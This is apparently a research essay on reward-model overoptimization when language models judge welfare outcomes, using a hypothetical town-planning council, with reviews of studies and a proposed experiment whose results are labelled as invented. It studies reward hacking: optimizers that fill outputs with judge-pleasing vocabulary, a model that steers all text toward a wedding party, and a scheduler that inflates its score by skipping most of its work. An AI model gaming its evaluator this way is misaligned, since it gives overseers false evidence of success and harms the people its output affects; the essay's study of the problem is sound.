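The judge and the plans are the same in every column. On the objective-list standard, overoptimization starts at c = 5, which best-of-n reaches with about 7 drafts, or 1.1 nats. On the desire standard, it starts at c = 7, which takes about 160 drafts, or 4.1 nats. On the hedonist standard, more optimization keeps making residents better off, so overoptimization never starts.

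Questionnaires don't fully avoid the choice. *Position* recommends established instruments such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing. Both rely on what people say about their own lives, so residents who are cheerful but have no choices could score highly on either. A council that thinks autonomy matters in itself has to record facts about it, such as whether residents can refuse a change to their street.

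*Position* identifies three tensions in deciding what to optimize, including one between autonomy and guidance. For chatbots, it proposes letting users choose how much the system challenges them and letting them overrule it. A council could similarly report residents' power to reverse a decision as a separate score, so that a high score for comfort can't make up for a lack of that power.

A gold score needs to specify when welfare is measured as well as which theory of welfare it uses, because immediate and long-term well-being can differ. People get used to new circumstances, so if the council surveys residents in the first month, it might record delight with the new shops that is gone by the fifth year. The regret of people who lost their allotments might last longer, or it might fade too.

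### Whose welfare counts, and how to add it up

The third tension is between the individual and the collective. Even with an agreed measure of each person's welfare, researchers building a gold standard must decide which people to include and how to combine their scores.

*Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, shows how much a judge's ratings can depend on whether it is given information about the user. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model, o3, rate its safety from 1 to 7. o3 rated the advice both with only the question and answer, and with an added profile of the user written by someone who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the ratings of the same answers from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat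 unsafe"). A diet plan that suits a healthy runner, for example, could harm a teenager who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

To test whether it would help if users mentioned such facts themselves, the researchers added up to five personal details to the question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge without the profile. The choice of details made little difference, because users said they would disclose mostly the same facts that professionals considered important.

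The researchers didn't check the judge against experts. A judge that lowered its score for any sign of poverty or illness would produce a similar pattern, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. A council should still use the gold standard to score a plan separately for different kinds of resident, such as a tenant with a disability and a homeowner with savings.

An overall average can then hide differences between groups of users. Over both topics and all three models, the average ratings in the study were about 5.4 for users with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high. In a hypothetical town where 60% of residents had low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high, the overall average would be 4.9, almost exactly what the judge gave without seeing any profile.

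Different ways of combining scores can reverse a ranking. Here are three invented plans that house different numbers of people.

| Plan | Welfare of each resident | Sum | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Ten people at 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Spacious | Four people at 9, one at 2 | 38 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Even | Six people at 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 6 |

The dense plan is best by the sum, the spacious plan by the average, and the even plan by the worst-off rule. The sum and the average give different winners only because the plans house different numbers of people. If the people who don't fit into a plan live somewhere else, the council arguably has to count them too. If there are ten people altogether and anyone without a home in the district has a welfare of 4, the totals are 50 for the dense plan, 58 for the spacious one and 52 for the even one. The dense plan then drops from first to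 last on the sum, but rises from second to first on the worst-off rule, because everyone in it has at least 5 and the other two plans leave some people at 4.

The sum also depends on where zero falls on the scale. If 4 is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad, each resident's contribution is their score minus 4. Counting only residents again, the dense plan totals 10, the spacious one 18 and the even one 12. Moving the zero point doesn't affect how the average or the worst-off rule ranks the plans.

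The economist John Harsanyi gave a formal argument for adding people's welfare together. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, he proved in 1955 that a social ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it obeys the standard axioms of expected utility and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and someone who cares especially about the worst-off can deny that a social ranking has to obey those axioms.

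Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to combine the two concerns by maximizing total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may be harmed. In the table, a rule that no resident may fall below 4 excludes the spacious plan. The council can then choose between the other two plans by sum or by average, although these measures still favor different plans.

The choice of rule also affects which gold standard is good enough, because a model that is accurate enough for comparing averages can still rank plans wrongly under the worst-off rule. Suppose a model predicts each resident's welfare but shrinks the differences from the plan's average by 60%, like the narrowest predictions in Powdthavee's study. In the spacious plan, the average is still 7.6, but the model puts the worst-off resident at 5.4 instead of 2. The worst-off rule would then rank the spacious plan above the dense one,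 where everyone is at 5.

### Whether welfare has a gold standard at all

Someone could object that these choices undermine the whole experiment. A chemist can check a cheap test against a better one because both are meant to measure the same quantity, but people disagree about what welfare is. Calling one measure "gold" makes a contested moral view look like a technical fact, and a judge could fail the test just because it rests on a different theory of welfare. *Position* takes seriously a related worry, that optimizing for well-being imposes particular values on people, and grants that letting users opt in doesn't entirely remove the problem.

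The best reply is that the experiment's results are conditional on a stated standard. It measures how far the judge's selections diverge from that standard as optimization pressure rises. A statement such as "on this formula, residents are worse off beyond 1.1 nats" can be true or false even if nobody agrees that the formula captures the good life.

The experiment is also easy to repeat with other gold standards. Selection uses only the judge's scores, so the council can rescore the same selected plans under each new standard. This takes almost no work when the standard is a formula.

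In the invented town, the three gold standards give different advice, but the disagreement is limited. All three improve from c = 3 to c = 5. At c = 7, the plan reaches 70% of the highest possible hedonist score, 100% of the highest desire score and 92% of the highest objective-list score. At c = 10, the figures are 100%, 57% and 0%. A council unsure which theory is right has a good reason to stop near 7, where no theory counts the result as a disaster. (The percentages depend on where each scale puts zero, so they are a rough guide.)

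Some outcomes can be judged without choosing a theory of welfare. A plan that leaves people in pain, without what they want and without friends is bad according to hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Evidence that a judge starts to select such plans under high optimization pressure would be a serious finding that both a hedonist and an objective-list theorist could accept.

Agreement between gold standards is less reassuring when they could share a mistake. Three language models prompted with three theories might all undervalue freedom, and their curves would then agree because of that error. The council should get its standards from different sources, such as a formula that includes autonomy, a panel of residents and a model. It should also publish all the curves, because an experimenter who can choose a standard after seeing the results can probably find one that makes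 the judge look safe.

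## A worked experiment on descriptions of outcomes

The parts needed for a full test have existed for years. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) trained language models to score how pleasant a short scenario is for the person in it, using pairs of scenarios that paid workers had written and ranked. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) called for regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes that an optimizer could exploit. Yet no published experiment seems to have searched for the descriptions of people's lives that a language model scores highest and then checked them against a gold standard. The closest published work searches for high-scoring descriptions but does not check them this way.

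### A search for AI policies, with a language model as judge

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of rules that would reduce three harms of generative AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the rules, such as requiring publishers to disclose any use of AI in stories. They proposed 31 rules for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in just over 2 billion ways.

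To score a combination, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote three short stories about life in 2029 as if the rules were law. The same model then rated each story from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm and for its magnitude, meaning how many people it affects. The judged harm reduction, M, was the drop in these ratings from the original stories to the rewritten ones, with a weight of 0.65 on severity and 0.35 on magnitude. The search maximized

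$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

where C is the cost of the rules as the research team estimated it, and D is how much members of the public wanted them. A genetic algorithm with 105 to 201 combinations per generation ran until it stopped finding improvements. One run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

| What the search maximized | Rules in the winning set | Drop in severity | Drop in magnitude |
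|---|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Harm reduction and low cost, equally | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm reduction, low cost and popularity, equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

When the search optimized only the judge's ratings, it added eight rules to the three in the second row, and judged severity fell by only another 0.09. Some of the added rules were unworkable. The experts considered four of the 12 rules in one winning set against sensationalism legally or technically infeasible, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. The search dropped any set with a story that the judge rated below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, but this happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases and didn't exclude those four rules.

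The researchers checked the judge against people in their main test, where 109 participants rated 18 stories. The judge's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude. With so few stories, the 95% interval around 0.79 is wide, from roughly 0.52 to 0.92. The stories also cover three different harms, so some of the agreement may come from telling the harms apart, as in Landesberg's chat data. The paper reports no human ratings of the stories the search selected.

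One of the printed examples shows why those ratings matter. The original story follows Jenna, a journalist who has lost her job to AI. In the rewritten version, which adds two rules about keeping journalism human, she reads a newspaper full of warmth and human detail but still doesn't work there. The prose is much gentler, and a judge might lower its severity rating for that reason alone, although the prompt instructed this judge to ignore prose style. The model that rewrote the story also determined what the rules achieved in it, so the search may have found rules that lead a language model to write calmer stories.

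Barnett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their scores track perceived harm reduction, and they offer the winning sets to policymakers as a starting point.

A partial check would be cheap. The team had already scored 1,000 random combinations for each harm to set the scales of its formula. If the stories still exist, the estimator from *WebGPT* could use them to produce a best-of-n curve up to n = 1,000. Participants earned $3 for rating six stories, and each story had about 36 raters, so human ratings cost about $18 per story or $55 per combination. Rating 100 combinations would cost around $5,500. But the raters would read the same gentle prose as the judge, so their scores couldn't distinguish a better outcome from a better description of it.

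Other studies include different parts of such an experiment. *LLM Economist* (2025) had a language model search for tax schedules for 100 simulated workers, but it measured welfare inside the simulation and used no text judge. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) searched for prompts that make a model's advice match its stated values, with another model judging the match. This measures consistency rather than how people fare. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-n, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on written strategies under the same sampling budget. It scored each strategy by translating it into fixed actions for an unchanging simulator.

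### Lists of facts and a formula to score them

The rest of this section proposes an experiment that would include the missing check. Nobody has run it.

Each outcome gives the levels of comfort, autonomy and company of four residents of a district, each from 0 to 10. The twelve numbers must add up to the district's budget. With a budget of 60, there are about 110 billion possible outcomes. The budget is essential because without it the best outcome would be 10 for everything, and any judge that gives higher scores for more of each good would rank it first. Districts differ in their budgets and in caps on particular numbers, such as an illness that limits one resident's comfort, so no single outcome is best everywhere.

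The gold formula gives each resident i a welfare equal to the geometric mean of the three goods, then reduces the average for inequality:

$$w_i = (c_i \times a_i \times k_i)^{1/3}, \qquad G = \bar{w} \times (1 - \text{Gini})$$

Here k is company, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same welfare, towards 1, when one person has all of it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) uses a formula of the same form to grade language models that hand out work in a simulated community, with return on investment in place of average welfare. Each plan in the following table spends 60 points.

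| Plan | Comfort, autonomy, company | Average welfare | Gold score | Worst-off resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5, 5, 5 for everyone | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Comfortable | 9, 2, 4 for everyone | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Divided | 8, 6, 6 for two people; 3, 4, 3 for two | 4.95 | 4.13 | 3.30 |

A judge that simply added up the goods would score all three equally. The formula includes one interaction between the goods within a life and another between residents, so the experiment can detect a judge that accounts for the first but neglects inequality, or the reverse.

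The lists contain settled facts and no risks, because comparisons may be a poor way to teach a model about chance. According to *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), training on comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of a model's probability onto outcomes outside the reference set. Alternatives such as training on observed outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. A developer who also wants forecasts of a plan's effects should probably train the forecaster separately.

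### The writer and the two judges

A writer model turns each list into about 300 words on life in the district, and the judge sees only this text. The writer also gets an instruction to sound warm, neutral or gloomy, chosen at random regardless of the list. Otherwise the writer would tend to describe good plans warmly, and a judge trained on its texts could learn to reward warmth.

One judge learns from comparisons. The experimenter samples lists, has the writer describe them, pairs texts about the same district, and uses the gold formula to label the better text in each pair. Because this labeling is automatic, the experimenter can use training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, with a tenth of each held out for testing.

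The other judge is a general language model prompted to assess how well off the residents are. Asking for a number from 0 to 10 is simple but produces many ties. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility score to the choices, for 136 to 168 options per domain. Larger sets can require too many queries. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) estimates that comparing every pair among 510 outcomes in five deployment contexts would take about 13 million queries per model, so it used only 50 outcomes to study how rankings shift with context. Such shifts are also a reason to keep the judge's instructions fixed here. A reasonable compromise is to score every text from 0 to 10 and directly compare only those tied for the lead.

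The trained judge is likely to fail because it saw too few comparisons or learned the writer's habits, and the prompted judge because of what it learned from ordinary text, which in older models included giving too little weight to freedom. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter can choose the training set that gives both judges about the same accuracy on held-out pairs, as Wang, Du and colleagues did with their Qwen and Llama proxies.

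### Separating the facts from the wording

A judge can overrate a text because it misvalues the facts or because the wording sways it. To separate these causes, the experimenter also has the judge score a version of each list written in a fixed template ("Resident 1 has comfort 9 out of 10, autonomy 2 out of 10 …"), which has no tone and leaves nothing out. Any difference between the template version's score and the gold score comes from how the judge values the facts. The difference between the judge's scores for the template version and the original text comes from the wording.

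A third error is possible, because the writer may misstate the list. A separate model therefore reads each text and recovers the twelve numbers. Write x for the true list, x̂ for the recovered one, t for the writer's text and τ for the template. With the judge's score J and the gold score G on a common scale,

$$J(t) - G(x) = \underbrace{J(t) - J(\tau(\hat{x}))}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{J(\tau(\hat{x})) - G(\hat{x})}_{\text{valuation}} + \underbrace{G(\hat{x}) - G(x)}_{\text{misstatement}}$$

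Suppose a text about the comfortable plan claims that residents largely run their own streets, and the reader model recovers an autonomy of 7 instead of the true 2. The judge gives the text 8.5 and the template version of the claimed facts 7.0 (both scores are invented). The gold formula gives the claimed facts 6.32 and the true facts 4.16. The judge's score for the text is therefore 4.34 too high, with 1.50 due to wording, 0.68 to valuation and 2.16 to misstatement. In the main runs, the experimenter removes the misstatement error by discarding any text whose recovered list is wrong. A separate run can keep those texts to test whether optimization favors them, as it did with the shopping advisers.

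The template is also a form of wording, and a judge might find lists of numbers confusing. Averaging over several templates reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Wording deserves this much attention because a search can exploit it without changing any facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt optimizer for a tool that finds defects in code. The optimizer began to fill every explanation with vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the tool's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The judge had matched the reference labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

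### Three methods and what each may change

The experiment runs best-of-n, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search in three versions each. In the first, the optimizer can change only the list, and the judge reads the template. In the second, the list is fixed and the optimizer can change only the prose. The true gain in this version is zero by construction, so any increase in the judge's score is an error caused by wording. In the third, the optimizer can change both.

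For best-of-n, the experimenter draws 1,024 plans for each of 500 districts, or 512,000 plans in total. Each is about 400 tokens long, so the writer produces about 205 million tokens.

**Reinforcement learning.** The policy first picks a list and then writes the text. Its KL divergence from the base policy π₀ splits exactly into two parts:

$$KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = KL\big(\pi(x) \,\|\, \pi_0(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\Big[KL\big(\pi(t \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(t \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

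The split measures how many nats come from changes in the facts and how many from changes in the prose. It can't replace the template, because a change in prose may be harmless, but it would help explain the judge's extra points.

In the evolutionary search, each mutation moves a point from one good or resident to another, so every list stays within the budget. Because the writer's output is random, the search may keep a mediocre list that happened to get a flattering description. The experimenter should have the writer describe each winner another 20 times and average the scores. If the average is far below the winning score, much of that score was luck.

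A useful fourth method is to search for a better prompt. This method revises the standing instructions the model follows when it plans and writes for every district, rather than searching for a single plan. Its advantage is that the experimenter can read the result. The experimenter would easily notice an instruction to mention the clinic in every opening sentence, but would still need to measure its effect on the plans.

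### Which measures of pressure survive

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimization through a model's weights, through selection among its outputs, and through its prompt. It separates limits on the artifact, such as prompt length or the number of edits, from limits on behavior, such as KL divergence. One added line can change a model's behavior far more than a page of additions, so the number of edits can't replace KL divergence as a measure of how much the behavior has changed.

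The table applies that distinction to this experiment.

| Measure | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | Search for a scenario | Search for a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples, n | Yes | No | No, since candidates descend from one another | No |
| KL divergence | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes, from the models' probabilities | Not in a useful form | Yes, if the model's probabilities are available |
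| Proxy gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge queries or tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance between lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

KL divergence fails as a measure of optimization in scenario search because the search returns a single text. If a procedure always returns the same text, its divergence from the base policy is the negative log of that text's probability under that policy. For a text of 400 tokens averaging 1 nat each, that is 400 nats. A text picked at random and then returned every time would give about the same value.

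The rarity of the winner's score is a workable substitute. If a share p of the base policy's plans score at least as high as the winner, the rarity is −ln p nats. This equals the divergence from the base policy of a procedure that draws plans from it until one scores that high. When none of a district's 1,024 sampled plans reaches the winner's score, p is below about 3/1,024 with 95% confidence, so the sample gives only a lower limit on the rarity, about 5.8 nats.

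Hosted models often don't expose their probabilities, so KL can't be computed for prompt search either. If a developer optimizes the prompt and then applies best-of-n, the usual formula bounds the divergence from the model with the new prompt, not from the original model, and the divergences from the two steps can't simply be added.

Queries can be counted for every method, but they don't all use the same number of tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-examined 600 runs in which language models evolved programs. A proposal from evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt included the current program and part of the archive. With equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on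 one geometry problem where editing a good program kept producing improvements. (By then sampling had levelled off but evolution hadn't, so a larger budget could widen the leads.) An experimenter testing a welfare judge should therefore count tokens, and shouldn't assume that evolution applies much more optimization pressure than best-of-n.

Distance between lists, such as the average change in each good from the base policy's mean, doesn't depend on the judge and makes sense for any method. But it stays at zero when only the wording changes.

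No measure of distance predicts the damage by itself. Wahi illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs and two proxies with different errors.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

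Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. Under best-of-n, true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.29 by n = 100. Proxy B overrates the most common output, so true reward falls immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2, and approaches zero as n grows, although the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. Wahi's stand-in for prompt search can shift the probabilities in only one way. This restriction helped under proxy A, where true reward ended at 0.60, but under proxy B true reward ended at 0.04. These are exact calculations on a toy problem without a language model, and real prompts may behave differently.

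He also derives a limit on how much the proxy–gold gap can change. If the judge's error always lies within a range of width R, the change after d nats is at most R√(d/2). On a scale from 0 to 10, the error can range from −10 to 10, so R is 20. Best-of-2, at 0.19 nats, could change the gap by up to 6.2 points. The limit is correct but far too loose to replace gold scores.

For this experiment, proxy gain, measured in standard deviations of the base policy's scores, is the best common axis for all methods. Within a single method, nats or n is easier to interpret.

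### Controls

At each level of n, the experimenter also picks one plan at random. Its gold score should stay flat as n increases, and if it doesn't, the code has an error. The experimenter also picks the plan with the highest gold score, which shows the largest gain possible at that n.

The experiment needs a judge with a known, planted flaw. Otherwise, a flat result could mean either that the real judge is sound or that the experiment is too weak to find a problem. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) tested their method with a synthetic reward model that favored wrong answers at a rate they had set. Here, the flawed judge could score plans as 0.7 × comfort + 0.3 × autonomy and ignore company. A clean result for a real judge is credible only if the experiment first detects overoptimization of this flawed judge.

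The welfare of the worst-off resident is a good second gold formula, since the lists already contain it. The choice of formula can matter even for training. *GTAlign* (2025) trained assistants on several combinations of user and model welfare. Social welfare was on average 7.2% higher with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which multiplies powers of the two, than with the other rewards.

A model from a second judge family rescores the selected plans but takes no part in selecting them. If its score falls while the first judge's rises, the flaw is specific to the first judge. If both scores rise while the gold score falls, both judges share the flaw. Correlation between judges limits how much extra judges help. By Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's formula, m equally good judges whose scores have a correlation of η are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two judges are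 equivalent to 1.33 independent judges, ten are equivalent to 1.82, and no number is equivalent to more than 2.

**Human checks at preset pressures.** Before the search, the experimenter fixes three levels of optimization pressure, such as n = 16, 64 and 1,024. At each level, for each of 100 districts, ten people compare the selected plan with an unselected one and choose where they would rather live. At the rate Barnett and colleagues paid, each person's comparison costs about $1, so all 3,000 cost about $3,000. These people read the templates, and a second group reads the writer's texts. Comparing the two groups' choices shows whether the prose sways people too.

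As a test for leaks, the judge occasionally gets the same text attached to two different lists. It should give both the same score. If its scores vary with the lists, the hidden facts are reaching it somehow, perhaps through a file name. Wahi recommends planting items like these to detect leaks, but warns against counting them in the main results.

The experimenter should also read some of the winners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a language model that was trained for positive sentiment and learned to steer every text towards a wedding party. An average score wouldn't reveal a similar failure here, such as every district receiving the same plan. When Oved and colleagues reran their winning programs, they found that the best transaction scheduler had scored five times the baseline because it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

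### Intervals, and what would count as no divergence

The district is the unit of analysis because plans for one district share its budget and caps. To get an interval, the experimenter resamples whole districts and recomputes the curve each time. If the selected plans' gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 across districts, 400 districts give a margin of about 0.10.

If seven levels of pressure are equally good and each is measured independently with a standard error of 0.1, the highest measurement will be 0.135 too high on average. The curve then seems to fall after its peak even though the levels are equally good. The experimenter can avoid this by using 100 districts to locate the peak and the other 400 to measure the fall. If the experimenter later corrects the judge for something like tone, the corrected judge needs to be tested on new districts.

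The experimenter also has to choose in advance the smallest fall that matters, here 0.2 standard deviations of the base policy's gold scores. If the whole interval for the fall lies above 0.2, the judge is overoptimized at that pressure. If the whole interval lies below 0.2, and the same experiment detected the planted flaw, there is no overoptimization up to that pressure. Any other result is inconclusive, including a fall that merely fails to reach statistical significance.

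"No divergence" is a stricter claim because it requires the proxy–gold gap itself to stay within 0.2 at every level. Almost any noisy judge will fail that test, even if more selection keeps helping people.

### An invented set of results

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are for a prompted judge under best-of-n, where both the list and the prose can change. Gains are in standard deviations of the base policy's plans, and both of the judge's columns use the scale of its template scores.

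| n | KL at most | Judge's gain, writer's text | Judge's gain, template | Gold gain | Worst-off resident's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.73 | 2.01 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 3.30 | 2.42 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.79 | 2.78 | 0.61 | −0.05 |

The gold score peaks at n = 64. By n = 1,024 it has fallen by 0.49 (interval 0.37 to 0.61), so the judge is overoptimized there. At n = 256 the fall is 0.17 (interval 0.06 to 0.28), which is inconclusive. Under the second formula, the worst-off resident at n = 1,024 is no better off than in an unselected plan.

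The valuation error grows faster than the wording error as n increases. At n = 4, the gap between the judge's gain and the gold gain is 0.54, of which wording accounts for 0.32 and valuation for 0.22, so an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that wording was the main problem. At n = 1,024, the gap is 3.18, and valuation accounts for 2.17 of it.

Suppose the developer acts on that conclusion and has the judge read templates instead. Selection no longer favors flattering texts, so it acts more strongly on the facts. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, best-of-256 on templates raises the judge's template score by about 2.8, as much as best-of-1,024 did on the writer's texts. If the gold score depends only on how strongly selection acts on the facts, it will be about 0.6 at n = 256, down from 0.93. The gold score would peak at a smaller n with the repaired judge, and a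 developer who kept n at 256 would leave the residents worse off than with the unrepaired judge.

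## Whether divergence curves from chat carry over to outcomes for people

The outcome experiment needs hundreds of thousands of generated plans and a gold formula to score them, so a council that already has a divergence curve from a chat assistant might hope to reuse it for its judge of town plans. Whether this works depends on how much of the curve the council wants to reuse.

| What carries over | What a council could then do | Evidence needed |
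|---|---|---|
| The shape: gold scores rise, then fall | Expect a turn and look for it | Gold scores for outcomes at several pressures, with a clear rise and a clear fall |
| The 2022 formula, with new values of α and β | Measure gold scores at low pressure and predict the rest | A curve fitted at low pressure that predicts high pressure better than rival formulas do |
| The safe level: the peak comes at the same number of nats | Set a limit without any gold scores for outcomes | Matching peaks on both tasks, for many judges |

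Gold scores for outcomes can rise and then fall, as they do in chat, without following the same formula. In the invented results for the outcome experiment, gold scores rose until n = 64 and then fell. Fitting the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), to the results at n = 4 and n = 16 gives α = 0.934 and β = 0.134, which puts the peak at about 12 nats, but the actual peak was near 3. At n = 1,024, the fitted curve predicts a gold gain of 1.48, compared with 0.61 in the table.

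The safe level of optimization doesn't carry over between judges even within chat, since Gao and colleagues found that β changed with the size of the proxy, and the peak in gold score moves with β. The claim that the safe level carries over from chat to outcomes for people is therefore worth testing only with the same judge on both tasks.

### Evidence from other training methods

The best argument for transfer is that similar curves have appeared under quite different training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used models that are tiny by current standards, so it is more a historical result than a guide to present systems. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind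 of comparisons, and ran each method at seven KL penalty strengths.

Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. With loose penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

This is good evidence for the shape, because none of these methods trains a separate reward model. The evidence for the formula is weaker. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic in d, which is the form of the 2022 best-of-n formula. The data therefore support using d rather than the KL divergence as the horizontal axis, but don't show which of the two 2022 formulas is right.

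The researchers attribute the fall to comparison data that don't fully determine which policy is best. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and another in which B beats A. A policy that gives A and B half the time each has the lowest possible DPO loss. A policy that always gives C has the same loss, even though C appears in no comparison. Any judge trained on a limited set of comparisons has gaps like this, which is a reason to expect a fall for town plans too.

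The 2026 chat experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured only the height of the peaks, but the paper's bound of σ√(2K) on the gold gain is a reason to expect part of the curve to carry over. The bound applies to any task where gold scores are normally distributed under the base policy, whether the texts are chat replies or town plans. It limits how fast people can benefit as divergence grows, but does not rule out a later fall.

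Outside chat, Lehman's search for engagement produced the same rise and fall in a simulated life. With the shopping advisers, the value of purchases fell from the start. A council should therefore expect a fall at some level of optimization pressure, but it may not see a rise first.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether gold scores keep rising, level off or fall depends a great deal on how often the judge makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the judge's score as

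$$M = G + \xi$$

where G is the true value and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to the average G among the top-scoring options as the selected share shrinks. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has light tails. A power law has heavy ones, because doubling the size of an error only divides its frequency by a constant.

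In this invented example, half the plans are good (true value 1) and half are worthless (true value 0), and the judge's errors don't depend on which plan it is scoring. The table gives the share of good plans among those that score above a threshold.

| Distribution of errors | Score above 2 | Score above 5 | Score above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |
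| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law (doubling the error divides its frequency by 5.7) | 85% | 64% | 57% |

To score above 10, a worthless plan needs an error above 10 and a good plan needs one above 9. With normal errors, errors above 9 are about 15,000 times as common as errors above 10, so nearly every plan that scores above 10 is good. With the power law, they are only 1.3 times as common, so a very high score is hardly any evidence of quality.

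El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern when true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true value of the selected options levels off if errors are exponential, but rises and then falls back to the average of unselected options if errors follow a power law. If true value and error both follow power laws, selection keeps working as long as true value has the heavier tail, meaning that excellent options are more common than enormous errors.

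A high correlation between judge and gold standard gives little protection against over-optimization. When the judge's errors are small and follow a power law, their results suggest selecting at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation. That minimum is about half of the options (0.7 nats of optimization) at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% (2 nats) at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

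*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem if errors make the proxy's scores heavy-tailed, because a policy can then reach any average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. For example, if one answer in a million scores above 1,000, a policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise matches the base policy raises the average score by about 10. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.08 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2 sampling. If those extreme scores are all errors, people gain nothing from the change.

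The same researchers prove the reverse for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

Their measurements suggest that chat reward models are on the safe side. Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The best token string found by an automated search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. These tests measured scores rather than errors, which would require knowing the true values, and the model is old. Still, the results are consistent with the fairly gentle curves from 2022.

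A welfare judge that scores from 0 to 10 can still make unlimited errors if true value has no floor, because the error is the score minus the true value. If the judge gives 9 to a plan that ends in disaster, the error is larger the worse the disaster is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point, which they call somewhat speculative, that when a measure has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal.

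I find this the most important difference between chat and outcomes.

 

Wrong answers to a riddle are all about equally bad, but the worst things that can happen to a town are far worse than its ordinary troubles. A judge of riddle answers and a judge of a town's welfare could therefore have equally well-behaved scores but errors with very different tails.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

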